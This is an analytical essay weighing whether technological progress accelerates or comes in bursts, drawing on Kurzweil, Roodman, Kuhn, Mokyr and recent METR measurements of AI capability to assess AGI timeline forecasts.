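# Whether technological progress accelerates or comes in bursts, and what that means for forecasting AI

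## What breakthroughs, applications and acceleration mean

Historians of technology have long disagreed about whether progress speeds up or comes in bursts with quiet stretches between them. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up the question because their predicted dates depend on the answer. Many of them want to know when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, will arrive. AGI has no past record to extend, so they look at how other technologies, or AI itself, have progressed so far.

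An AGI forecast can depend heavily on whether breakthroughs speed up, slow down or keep a steady pace. *Question 5*, an essay on AGI timelines, asks forecasters how many major breakthroughs still separate today's AI from AGI, how long the next one will take, and whether each breakthrough makes the following one come sooner, later or neither. Its imaginary forecaster, Bob, thinks AGI needs two more breakthroughs and expects the next within three years. That leaves three intervals: from now to the first breakthrough, from the first to the second, and from the second to AGI. With a first interval of the full three years and the same view of present-day AI, Bob would expect AGI in nine years if the intervals stay equal, five and a quarter if each is half as long as the one before, and twenty-one if each is twice as long.

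Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disagreements over whether AI will transform society are mostly about the history of technology, more than about AI itself. They sort expectations by how fast innovations arrive relative to bottlenecks. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster, stays steady if innovations keep pace, and becomes runaway if innovations outpace bottlenecks. This is a useful sketch, but it combines having an idea with spreading it, and the two can happen at very different speeds.

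### Breakthroughs and what people do with them

A breakthrough is a discrete discovery or invention that opens a new line of work. Examples are the transistor and, in AI, the Transformer, the neural-network design that underlies today's large language models. Application is the later work of improving, combining and spreading what breakthroughs have made possible. The pocket radio, for example, was an application of the transistor. Telling the two apart takes judgement. The integrated circuit, which put many transistors on one piece of silicon, could be classed as a breakthrough or an application, and the choice affects how many breakthroughs are counted.

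Much of AI's advance may be application in this sense. Henshall (2023), in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, contrasted the popular picture of unpredictable flashes of insight with AI's record, which follows data, algorithms and compute (the amount of calculation used to train a system). But "algorithms" includes both minor savings of compute and inventions on the scale of the Transformer, which blurs the contrast. A letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Think Technology is Moving Fast?* (2024), held that the underlying technology had sped up over the previous two years but that applications had sped up more.

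Breakthroughs sometimes replace a paradigm, the shared approach within which a field works. Astronomers refined an Earth-centred system for well over a thousand years before they replaced it with a Sun-centred one. *Question 5* uses "major breakthrough" only for insights of this size, and its candidates in AI are deep learning, Q-learning (a way for a program to learn from rewards) and the Transformer.

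Within a paradigm, improvement often follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, then levelling off at a ceiling. The spread of internet use is a standard example, since the share of people online cannot pass 100%. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate (the percentage gain per year) falls linearly as the level rises towards the ceiling, so at 5% of the ceiling it is still 95% of its initial value. Early growth therefore looks almost exactly like exponential growth, which has a constant growth rate, and the ceiling is very hard to identify from early data. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who has fitted many of these curves, fitted one to internet use in 2005 and expected the share to settle at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put the current figure for the United States at around 92%, and still rising.

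The arrival rate is the average number of breakthroughs per year. Five in half a century make an arrival rate of 0.1, the same kind of figure that seismologists quote for large earthquakes on a fault. An average leaves the spacing open, and for that the standard starting point is the Poisson process, a model of events that occur independently of one another at a given arrival rate. The clicks of a Geiger counter beside a weak radioactive source behave this way. With an arrival rate λ, the chance of exactly k events in t years is

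e^(−λt) × (λt)^k / k!

If breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant average rate of 0.1 a year, a given decade has a 37% chance of bringing none and about an 8% chance of bringing three or more. Long gaps and clusters therefore appear even when nothing causes them. However long a gap has lasted, the expected wait for the next breakthrough is still ten years. A claim that breakthroughs come in bursts needs evidence of more clustering than this.

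### Three things "accelerating" can mean

In the weakest sense of the word, progress accelerates when each year's gain is larger than the last. Exponential growth meets this definition. Something that starts at 100 and grows 10% a year gains 10, then 11, then 12.1. Under Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, each doubling adds as many transistors as the chip already had, while the growth rate stays at about 41% a year. The same growth can therefore be called "accelerating" or "constant". It curves upwards on an ordinary chart and is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount.

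A stronger claim is that the growth rate itself rises, so that doublings take less and less time. A much-discussed possible example is the time horizon of AI models, measured by METR, a Berkeley organisation that tests them. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That is a constant rate of a little over threefold a year, though they thought the trend might have sped up in 2024. By early 2026 the post *METR Time Horizons* put the pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. If that pace holds, it is acceleration in the stronger sense, but the post forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

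Another claim is that breakthroughs arrive more often. *Question 5* uses games to illustrate how the pace of research might change. In a sudoku, each square filled makes the next one easier, so solutions come faster and faster. In chess, the opening moves are nearly automatic and the hard thinking comes later. In a football match, a goal is about as hard to score in the second half as in the first. Research might resemble any of these games, and the essay does not argue for one in particular.

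If the growth rate rises, yearly gains must rise too, because a year's gain is the growth rate multiplied by the level, and both are going up. This is the only dependable link between the growth rate, yearly gains and the frequency of breakthroughs. Yearly gains can rise while the growth rate falls, as when a quantity goes 100, 120, 142, 166. Its gains are 20, 22 and 24, but its growth rate falls from 20% to 17%. The growth rate can rise while breakthroughs arrive at a steady pace, provided each one is bigger than the last or companies spend more on applying the old ones. Breakthroughs can also come often while performance barely improves.

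### Ten times better every ten years

Suppose that one breakthrough comes every ten years and that each multiplies the performance of some device by ten. Starting from 1, performance is 10 after one decade, 100 after two and 1,000 after three, so the gain is 9 in the first decade, 90 in the second and 900 in the third. On average, performance grows by 10^(1/10) − 1, or about 26% a year, which is equivalent to doubling about every three years. Breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate of 0.1 a year and the average growth rate stays the same, even though the curve looks explosive on an ordinary chart.

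The growth is steep only because each breakthrough multiplies performance. If each one added 9 units instead, performance would go 1, 10, 19, 28, and the percentage growth rate would fall towards zero, even if the breakthroughs came at the same times.

The calculation also leaves open how the tenfold gain spreads over its decade. It might come all at once, as a discontinuity, meaning a single step worth many years of progress at the previous pace. Or engineers might achieve it gradually through steady application, with a gain of 26% every year. A forecaster who knows only the long-run trend will do well over thirty years in either case, but will do well over one year only if progress is smooth. If the gain comes in a single step, a forecast of 26% is wrong every year, because nine years in ten bring no gain and the tenth brings 900%.

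Smooth performance growth of 26% a year could come from one large breakthrough per decade that engineers applied evenly, or from hundreds of small improvements and no breakthrough. A forecaster cannot tell which from the performance curve.

### More discoveries, less in each

A reader's comment on *Question 5* describes the opposite case, under the name "Zeno's breakthrough". Discoveries come at year 1, year 1.5, year 1.83, year 2.08 and so on, with gaps of a half, a third, then a quarter of a year. The gaps shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit, so discoveries never stop coming, and from the third year on their number multiplies by roughly 2.7 every year. Each discovery adds half as much knowledge as the one before, starting from 1 unit, so the total never reaches 2 units.

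The essay's author replied that an eighth or a sixteenth of a unit hardly deserves to be called a breakthrough. The commenter answered that this is the problem. If the cut-off is a sixteenth of a unit, breakthroughs come at years 1, 1.5, 1.83, 2.08 and 2.28, with a shorter gap each time, until the discovery at year 2.45 falls below the cut-off and the series ends without warning. If somebody lowers the cut-off, the chart continues to show acceleration.

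Halving is a drastic assumption, but the commenter noted that the same thing happens more gradually if each discovery is worth 99% as much as the one before. Total knowledge then cannot exceed 100 units.

| End of year | Discoveries so far | Total knowledge if each is worth half the last | Total knowledge if each is worth 99% of the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.75 | 3.0 |
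| 3 | 10 | 1.998 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 30 | just under 2 | 26.0 |
| 5 | 82 | just under 2 | 56.1 |
| 6 | 226 | just under 2 | 89.7 |
| 7 | 615 | just under 2 | 99.8 |

In the right-hand column, a rising count of discoveries produces an S-curve in knowledge. At the end of year 6, discoveries are multiplying and knowledge has just had its largest yearly gain so far, about 34 units. The following year adds 10, and after that there is almost nothing left to add. The earliest sign of the slowdown was the growth rate, which had been falling since year 4.

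### Counting events, performance, output or use

Disputes about acceleration often depend on what each side measures. It could be events (how many breakthroughs occur), performance (how well the best device does), output (what an economy produces with a technology) or use (how many people adopt it, and how heavily they use it). These measures can change at different rates. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* notes that Moore's law held for more than fifty years, while Fisher and Severini point to economics literature that finds productivity growth slowing in most industrialised countries over the past several decades. Part of the difference is diffusion lag, the time between a breakthrough and its wide use.

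The same split appears inside a single company. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its median researcher's daily use of AI coding agents, valued at list prices, reached $2,400 in October 2026, up 62% in one month. The agents' estimated success on research tasks worth two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These three measures rose at different speeds. The success rates must eventually flatten, however fast the agents improve, because they cannot pass 100%.

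A forecaster who measures AI progress by performance still has to choose a scale and a sample. Many use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon (at 80% success, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%). By that rule, a steady climb in points is exponential growth in task length, and a faster climb means the growth rate has risen. Anthropic's own version of the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted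 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk.

Whether one laboratory's record supports "a burst" or "acceleration" also depends on which models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone who looks only at publicly released models can defend a story of one sudden step, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with an otherwise unchanged pace. Mowshowitz thinks that story becomes untenable once the company's unreleased models are included.

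Noise adds to these problems, because a change in the growth rate is harder to detect than growth itself. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide that Lee could not say whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artifact. METR (2026) had already conceded, when it revised its tasks in January, that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

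Naam objects that benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Naam calculates that AI reaches 80% success only on real tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, while estimates from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer. If the gap stays constant, it has no bearing on acceleration. A 33-fold gap delays useful performance by only about five doublings, which a fast exponential soon covers. Naam's stronger point is that the gap has been widening, since OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from the benchmarks predicted. If so, benchmark performance and useful performance grow at different rates, and a forecast has to specify which one it covers.

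AI forecasts can draw on three competing interpretations of the history of technology. The first, best known from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, is that each advance supplies the tools for the next, so progress keeps speeding up. The second is that progress depends on rare insights, separated by long periods of routine application. The third is that each breakthrough takes more research effort than the one before, so progress keeps its pace only while that effort keeps growing.

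## The case that technological progress accelerates

The American historian Henry Adams tried to measure accelerating progress in 1904, in a chapter called *A Law of Acceleration*. He estimated that the useful power the world got from coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He found that steamship power had grown at a similar rate. In 1905 anyone with a little money could cross the ocean on a ship of 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough.

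A ten-year doubling is ordinary exponential growth, at about 7% a year. Adams believed that the growth rate itself had risen. He supposed that doublings had taken 25 or 50 years in the eighteenth century, though he had no data that far back and said that theory could assume what it liked. From this he forecast that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. By 1909, according to Fisher and Severini, Adams expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

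The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). In it, Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" after which human affairs could not go on as before. Later writers often quote the sentence as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's summary of the conversation. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity grows to infinity, as 1/x does when x approaches zero from above. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, used the word in a magazine article in 1983. In a paper for a NASA symposium ten years later, he tied it mainly to machines more intelligent than people, which would go on to design better machines.

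### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that people build each stage of technology with the tools of the stage before, so progress speeds up as the tools improve. For example, engineers design chips on computers, then use the better computers that result to design the next chips. This process can start without a superhuman machine. Companies also spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which speeds progress further. Kurzweil regards biological evolution as an earlier run of the same process, in which DNA and then brains made the next steps quicker.

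Kurzweil accepts that any particular technology follows an S-curve and eventually stalls, but his law is about the succession of technologies. As one approach nears its limit, the pressure to find another grows, and the new one starts its own S-curve from a higher level. For example, transistors took over when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and still keep a vacuum inside them. Over a long enough period, a series of these curves looks like one continuous exponential.

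Computing is the main example. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. They span five kinds of hardware: electromechanical machines like those used in the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors, and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits. Even on a logarithmic chart, the line bent upwards. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

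This is good evidence that the growth rate rose, and it covers a century and several changes of technology. It is much weaker evidence that breakthroughs came more often, which Kurzweil also claims. He says that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade and that the doubling time is shrinking, so the twenty-first century should bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. Yet his essay dates the integrated circuit, the fifth kind of computing hardware, to about 1958. By 2001 it had lasted 43 years with no successor, while relays, tubes and separate transistors had all come and gone in about twenty. Kurzweil expected the sixth kind, three-dimensional circuits, to take over in the 2010s.

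Kurzweil could correctly answer that engineers invented a good deal during the integrated-circuit era, such as pipelining, which lets a processor work on several instructions at once, but most of these inventions applied existing breakthroughs. The computing record fits engineers applying a few breakthroughs faster and faster at least as well as it fits the breakthroughs themselves speeding up.

### The equations behind the law

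The 2001 essay includes a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power:

V = C₁W and dW/dt = C₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C₁C₂W. Knowledge and computing power therefore grow at a constant percentage rate, which is plain exponential growth, like Moore's law.

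To get acceleration in the stronger sense, Kurzweil adds spending on computers, N, which grows exponentially on its own account. The gain in knowledge now depends on the total amount of computing, N × V:

dW/dt = C₂NV = C₁C₂NW

The growth rate of knowledge is now C₁C₂N, and because N grows exponentially, so does the growth rate. If N grows as e^(nt) and k stands for C₁C₂, the solution is

V = V₀ × exp[(k/n)(e^(nt) − 1)]

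This is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent is itself growing exponentially. The solution printed in the essay is different. It simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², in which the growth rate rises only along a straight line. The mistake does little harm, since Kurzweil's own assumptions lead to the stronger result and the formula he fitted to the historical machines is a true double exponential:

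calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

By this formula, power per dollar doubled every 4.1 years in 1900 and every 1.2 years in 2000. The growth rate rose 3.4-fold over the century, doubling about every 57 years. Kurzweil uses the name "law of accelerating returns" both for this trend and for the claim that paradigm shifts become twice as frequent every ten years. The acceleration in power per dollar is very mild by comparison, since the second claim would make paradigm shifts a thousand times as frequent after a century.

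The result also depends heavily on the first assumption, that each new piece of knowledge adds a fixed amount of computing power. Kurzweil calls this conservative, because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already tried the alternative in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), which assumes that each addition to knowledge (W) multiplies computing power (V), so that V = e^W. While a constant number of people do the research, W rises steadily and V grows exponentially. If computers do all the research and W grows at a rate equal to V, then dV/dt = V², so V = 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at date T.

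So one small change to an assumption turns rapid growth into infinite growth on a particular day. Nobody has a unit for "world knowledge", so it is hard to say which version is closer to the truth. The model shows how feedback could cause acceleration, but the data behind it are all measurements of V. A steady rise in research budgets for unrelated reasons could produce the same upward curve.

Kurzweil forecasts growth that stays finite at every date. Under his fitted formula, $1,000 buys the processing power of one human brain in about 2023 and of all human brains in about 2049. As *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts, Kurzweil has repeatedly said that AI will be able to do anything a human can by 2029, and he puts the Singularity in 2045. By "Singularity" he means change too fast for unaided people to follow, which is a weaker claim than infinite growth.

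### A chart of milestones

Kurzweil (2005) offered separate evidence that breakthroughs arrive faster and faster, in a chart from *The Singularity Is Near* called "Countdown to Singularity". Each dot is a milestone, such as the Cambrian explosion, agriculture, printing or the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago it happened, and the vertical axis shows how long the next milestone took to follow. Both axes are logarithmic. The dots fall near a straight line, from a gap of two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells to a gap of fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

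Kurzweil expected critics to object that he had picked the events himself, so he plotted fifteen lists of milestones from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points fell along the same line, with somewhat more scatter. Theodore Modis, who compiled two of the fifteen lists, had merged such lists into 28 clusters, which also fell along the line. Modis expects the pace to peak, though his forecast of internet use was much too low.

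After seeing Kurzweil's slides at a conference, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" with points that suit the curve. Lanier argued that a pessimist could choose events in space exploration that show decline, from Sputnik through Apollo and the space shuttle to the failed Mars missions of the 1990s. He also listed the American Revolution, the Civil War, women's suffrage, civil rights, the anti-war movement and gay rights, a series that accelerates towards a moral singularity in about 1969. Lanier was nine that year and remembers people's disappointment when the singularity didn't arrive. He sees history as a scatter of local bursts.

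Kurzweil replied to Lanier that the trend gets clearer as he adds more points, and asked whether Lanier really thought a calculator from 1901 offered better value than a computer from 2001. This is a fair defence of the computing chart, since anyone can measure calculations per dollar and people would notice if he left out a good machine. It doesn't defend the milestone chart, where someone has to decide which inventions count, such as including the wheel but not the plough.

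In the same exchange, Kurzweil conceded that transport had reached the top of its S-curve, and said that people now meet many of their travel needs through communications. He wrote that only the processing and movement of information was growing exponentially, whereas the 2001 essay had applied the law to "all of technology". The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't support most of what the milestone chart was meant to prove, since the chart includes agriculture and the steam engine.

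Part of the chart's neatness comes from its logarithmic axes. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) points out that doubling or halving any value on such a chart barely moves its point. On an axis covering nine powers of ten, a twofold error shifts a point by about a thirtieth of the axis, so events misdated by thousands of years would still appear to fit the trend.

A more damaging objection is that the way people choose events for their lists could produce the line. The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) gives a short proof. Suppose someone wants a list that covers all of history and includes a few recent events, and so spaces the entries evenly on a logarithmic timeline, for example at 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years ago. The gaps between them are 90, 900 and 9,000 years, so each gap is nine-tenths of the age of the event that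 begins it. Plotted Kurzweil's way, the entries form a perfectly straight line, whatever the events are.

Even without deliberate spacing, the dots can only fall in a limited part of the chart. The next event on a list must happen before the present, so the gap after an event can never be longer than the event's age, which rules out the half of the chart above the diagonal. Dots can fall well below the diagonal only if two very old events are close together, which rarely happens on a list of 28 items that goes back to the origin of the Milky Way.

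None of this proves that milestones came at a steady rate. People surely invented more in the twentieth century than in any century of the Stone Age, and the same blogger attributes much of the acceleration over the past two thousand years to having more people to invent things. But the chart can't separate a real acceleration from a tendency to remember recent events better. The blogger points out that someone in 1600 would have found plenty of earth-shattering events in the previous hundred years, which a modern author reduces to "the Reformation". Using fifteen lists doesn't remove this bias, because all the list-makers look back from roughly the same date.

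Kevin Kelly, in *The Singularity Is Always Near* on his blog The Technium, suspects that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that a singularity was imminent. Kelly gives no list of milestones from 1800, but one would be a useful test. If milestones really have become more frequent towards the present, a list made in 1800 should contain very few from the decades just before it. If it contains as many as modern lists do for the late twentieth century, the apparent acceleration comes from how people choose milestones.

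Extending the line also gives absurd results. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended the chart, which stopped about thirty years earlier, to the previous month. On that line, major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that extending a line on a chart with two logarithmic axes is invalid, and that this one was only meant to show past acceleration. For the future he preferred a chart with an ordinary time axis, such as his chart of how quickly the telephone, television and mobile phone came into mass use. But that chart measures diffusion lag, the time inventions take to spread, which can shrink whether or not inventions arrive faster.

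Kurzweil's chart also conflicts with his law. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, an article in a journal of long-range history, recommends plotting the number of paradigm shifts per year, which is one divided by the gap between shifts. If each gap is a fixed share of the time left before some date, the rate is proportional to 1/(time left), the same formula as in Moravec's runaway case. A straight line on Kurzweil's axes therefore represents growth that becomes infinite on a set date, but under his law growth never becomes infinite.

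### Infinite output on a set date

Researchers have found the same curve in figures for world population and output, which don't depend on anyone's choice of milestones. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to two thousand years of population estimates. The fit was very good, and the curve implied an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date meant as a joke. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer extended the population data back a million years and added a theory of why growth should follow this curve.

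The theory is a loop with three links. A larger population has more ideas, and everybody can use an idea once one person has had it. Better techniques then raise output, and for most of history people turned extra output into more surviving children. The next generation is larger and has ideas faster still. As a result, growth depends on size, which Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes as

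growth rate of y = s × y^B

Here y is world output, s is a constant, and B is how strongly growth responds to size. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. For any B above zero the solution is

y = [sB(T − t)]^(−1/B)

and y becomes infinite at date T. Economists call this hyperbolic growth.

This happens because each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^B, so the next doubling takes 1/2^B as long. These shrinking intervals add up to a finite total, like the halving discovery times in "Zeno's breakthrough". In the table, each economy's first doubling takes 100 years.

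| | B = 0 (exponential) | B = 0.55 (Roodman's estimate) | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 100 years | 100 years | 100 years |
| 2nd doubling | 100 years | 68 years | 50 years |
| 5th doubling | 100 years | 22 years | 6 years |
| 10th doubling | 100 years | 3 years | 10 weeks |
| Output infinite after | never | 316 years | 200 years |

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fits the equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, adding random shocks so that a plague or a bad climate can set growth back. In one simulated history, output explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE. The real record is close to the middle of the simulated range. Starting from output in 2019, the model's median date for output to become infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the modeled chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10^69.

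Roodman doesn't believe this literally, and nobody should, because the tiny probability holds only if the equation is correct. The ancient figures are also rough. Roodman quotes a joking admission, from a standard source of population estimates, that its numbers were occasionally made up. Output in 10,000 BCE is a guess of 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400, and the next figure is for 5,000 years later.

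When Roodman tests the model on data that was not used to fit it, it also predicts too little growth in some periods and too much in others. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above 90% of the paths that the model produced from earlier data, which suggests that the industrial revolution was a break with the past. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a different reading, that growth came in a few separate exponential phases, each faster than the last.

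Population was the first to fall below the accelerating trend. Its growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, and the Friday on which von Foerster projected that population would become infinite passed last month. Output has fallen below the trend more gradually. Roodman's fit to the whole record implies growth of more than 6% a year by 2019, but output grew by 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019, doubling over that period. Some of that growth came from countries such as China catching up. In the richest countries, growth in output per person has hardly changed in a very long time. Roodman puts the US average at 1.7% a year since 1820, and *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) treats growth at the economic frontier as constant for 150 years.

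The usual explanation for why growth stopped accelerating is that people have fewer children as they get richer, so extra output no longer produces extra inventors. On this account, the acceleration was real and came largely from population growth. A reader commenting on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* adds that models of early growth naturally stop working later. The same would happen if growth followed an S-curve.

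Roodman replies that steady growth is the harder thing to explain. In standard economic models, output grows at a constant rate only if the modeller assumes that rate. Population growth is the best natural candidate for a constant source, but in the United States it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, and growth per person didn't fall with it. Roodman therefore can't rule out that the last two centuries are a temporary departure from the curve. I find this less persuasive than the demographic account, which explains when the departure began, but it leaves the long-run theory intact. If some other kind of worker could replace the missing inventors, and output could pay for more of them, the old feedback loop would resume. Davidson examines whether AI could do this and push world growth above 30% a year before 2100.

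## The case that progress comes in bursts

People who think progress comes in bursts usually accept the long upward curves. But they argue that a single field can go decades without a major new idea and then get several within a few years, and that nobody can predict when this will happen. Most of their evidence comes from the histories of particular sciences and industries, where the unevenness is easier to see than in global totals.

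### Kuhn's cycle

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that most scientists spend their careers on what he called normal science. They share a paradigm, which at first solves only a few problems but promises to solve many more, and they work to fulfill that promise by measuring constants, building instruments and extending the theory to new cases. Kuhn called this mop-up work, and it can take a long time. Almost a century passed between the *Principia* and the first machine that clearly demonstrated Newton's second law of motion, and it took about as long to build an apparatus that could measure the strength of gravity.

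Normal science also narrows what researchers notice. Kuhn wrote that phenomena that don't fit the paradigm are "often not seen at all". Some misfits, which he called anomalies, remain unexplained despite every attempt, and if they are serious enough the field enters a crisis. Researchers then try experiments almost at random, argue about philosophy and propose speculative theories. If a new paradigm replaces the old one, Kuhn called the change a scientific revolution, and normal science resumes on the new terms.

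Kuhn's account of scientific crises gives a reason to expect discoveries to cluster. In a crisis, scientists focus on the problem area and stop explaining oddities away. Chemists who knew that something was wrong with the eighteenth-century theory of combustion found several new gases, including oxygen. New optical effects accumulated just before and during the rise of the wave theory of light, and from about 1895 physicists made a string of discoveries as quantum mechanics emerged. This mechanism would cause more clustering than a Poisson process, in which events are independent. Kuhn gave examples of it but no counts, and only statistical tests on dated lists of discoveries can show how common it is.

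Kuhn's account is not much use for predicting dates. Sometimes a new paradigm appears before most people have noticed a crisis. Lavoisier deposited a sealed note on his new chemistry less than a year after the first thorough study of the old theory's problems with weight, but the theories of Copernicus and Einstein came long after the first signs of trouble. Kuhn wrote that the final insight comes "all at once, sometimes in the middle of the night", and he thought we might never understand how it happens.

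A revolution can also happen without improving performance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn*, Kuhn judged that Copernicus's Sun-centred system predicted the positions of the planets no better than Ptolemy's. Kepler later made the predictions accurate, using Tycho Brahe's precise observations. Someone tracking only predictive accuracy would have missed the breakthrough when it happened. Whether a discovery is revolutionary can depend on the observer's field. Kuhn thought that X-rays overturned a paradigm for physicists who studied radiation, while astronomers could treat them as one more fact.

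### Large inventions and small ones

The economic historian Joel Mokyr described a similar rhythm in technology. His *Punctuated Equilibria and Technological Progress* (1990) borrows the term "punctuated equilibria" from evolutionary biology, where Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould had used it for species that barely change for long periods and then change quickly. Mokyr's book of the same year, *The Lever of Riches*, distinguishes macroinventions from microinventions. Macroinventions, such as the windmill, the mechanical clock, the Jacquard loom and the balloon, have no obvious precedent. Microinventions adapt and refine them.

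According to a summary of the book in Theories About Engineering's *Technology Creativity as the Lever of Economic Progress*, people make microinventions by deliberately searching for improvements, so economic incentives can explain a good deal about them. Macroinventions depend much more on individual genius and luck, which makes their timing hard to explain. Microinventions bring smaller and smaller gains without new macroinventions, and macroinventions may hardly work until microinventions refine them. *Bottom up or top down* (2018) credits hundreds of little-known artisans and engineers with making the great inventors' machines work better and break down less.

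Mokyr (1997), in *Are We Living in the Middle of an Industrial Revolution?*, names three periods with clusters of macroinventions: the British Industrial Revolution, the decades from about 1860 to 1900, and the years since 1950. Between 1500 and 1740, inventors mostly refined existing technology. Many inventions of the Industrial Revolution could have come much earlier or much later, depending on when "the right person happened to walk into the right alley".

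Mokyr's explanation for this pattern makes it a weaker guide to the present. Eighteenth-century inventors often knew that a technique worked without knowing why, so they couldn't tell what would fail and wasted a lot of effort. Henry Cort found a good way to turn cast iron into bar iron in 1784, but finely tuned alloys weren't possible until scientists worked out the principles of metallurgy in the second half of the nineteenth century. In *Science, Technology, and Knowledge* (1998), Mokyr calls research before the twentieth century too haphazard to count as "production". Modern engineers usually understand the principles much better, so Mokyr thought today's technology was unlikely to develop in the same pattern. He therefore warned against forecasting by historical analogy, though he added that luck still matters more than people like to admit.

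### Ferment and routine in industry

Evidence from the twentieth century is therefore more useful. In 1986 the management researchers Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson published a study of the cement, airline and minicomputer industries from their beginnings to 1980. They found long periods of small improvements, occasionally interrupted by a technological discontinuity. Established firms usually introduced the discontinuities that built on existing skills, while new firms usually introduced those that made the old skills worthless.

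In 1990 Anderson and Tushman studied what happens after a technological breakthrough in the cement, glass and minicomputer industries. A breakthrough began what they called an era of ferment, in which rival designs competed until one became the standard. Smaller improvements to that standard followed until the next breakthrough. The winning design was never the original breakthrough, and it always lagged behind the industry's best technology. Most of the technical progress in all three industries happened during the eras of ferment.

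That last result is the best support for the bursts view in this literature, because it concerns measured progress and not just memorable inventions. It also makes breakthroughs harder to separate from applications, since much of the work in an era of ferment is varying and improving an existing breakthrough. Three industries are a small sample, and the researchers could identify the breaks only in hindsight. A manager during an era of ferment wouldn't have known how long it would last.

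### Why a field goes quiet

Sometimes researchers have exhausted a line of work. Propellers lose effective thrust at around 65–75% of the speed of sound, so further refinement would not have produced a propeller airliner much faster than that. Engineers can often predict such limits, even if they don't know what will replace the technology.

In other cases the idea exists but a tool is missing. *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry* (Rosenberg, Thompson and Belsley, 1978) describes an example. Swept-back wings delay the sharp rise in drag near the speed of sound, but propeller aircraft couldn't fly fast enough to benefit. Jet engines made those speeds possible, but needed swept wings to reach their full potential. When engineers first conceived the jet engine, nobody had suggested sweeping the wings for this purpose, and the study calls it "fortuitous"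 that the two advances appeared at about the same time. If one had come twenty years later, airliners would have made little use of the other in the meantime.

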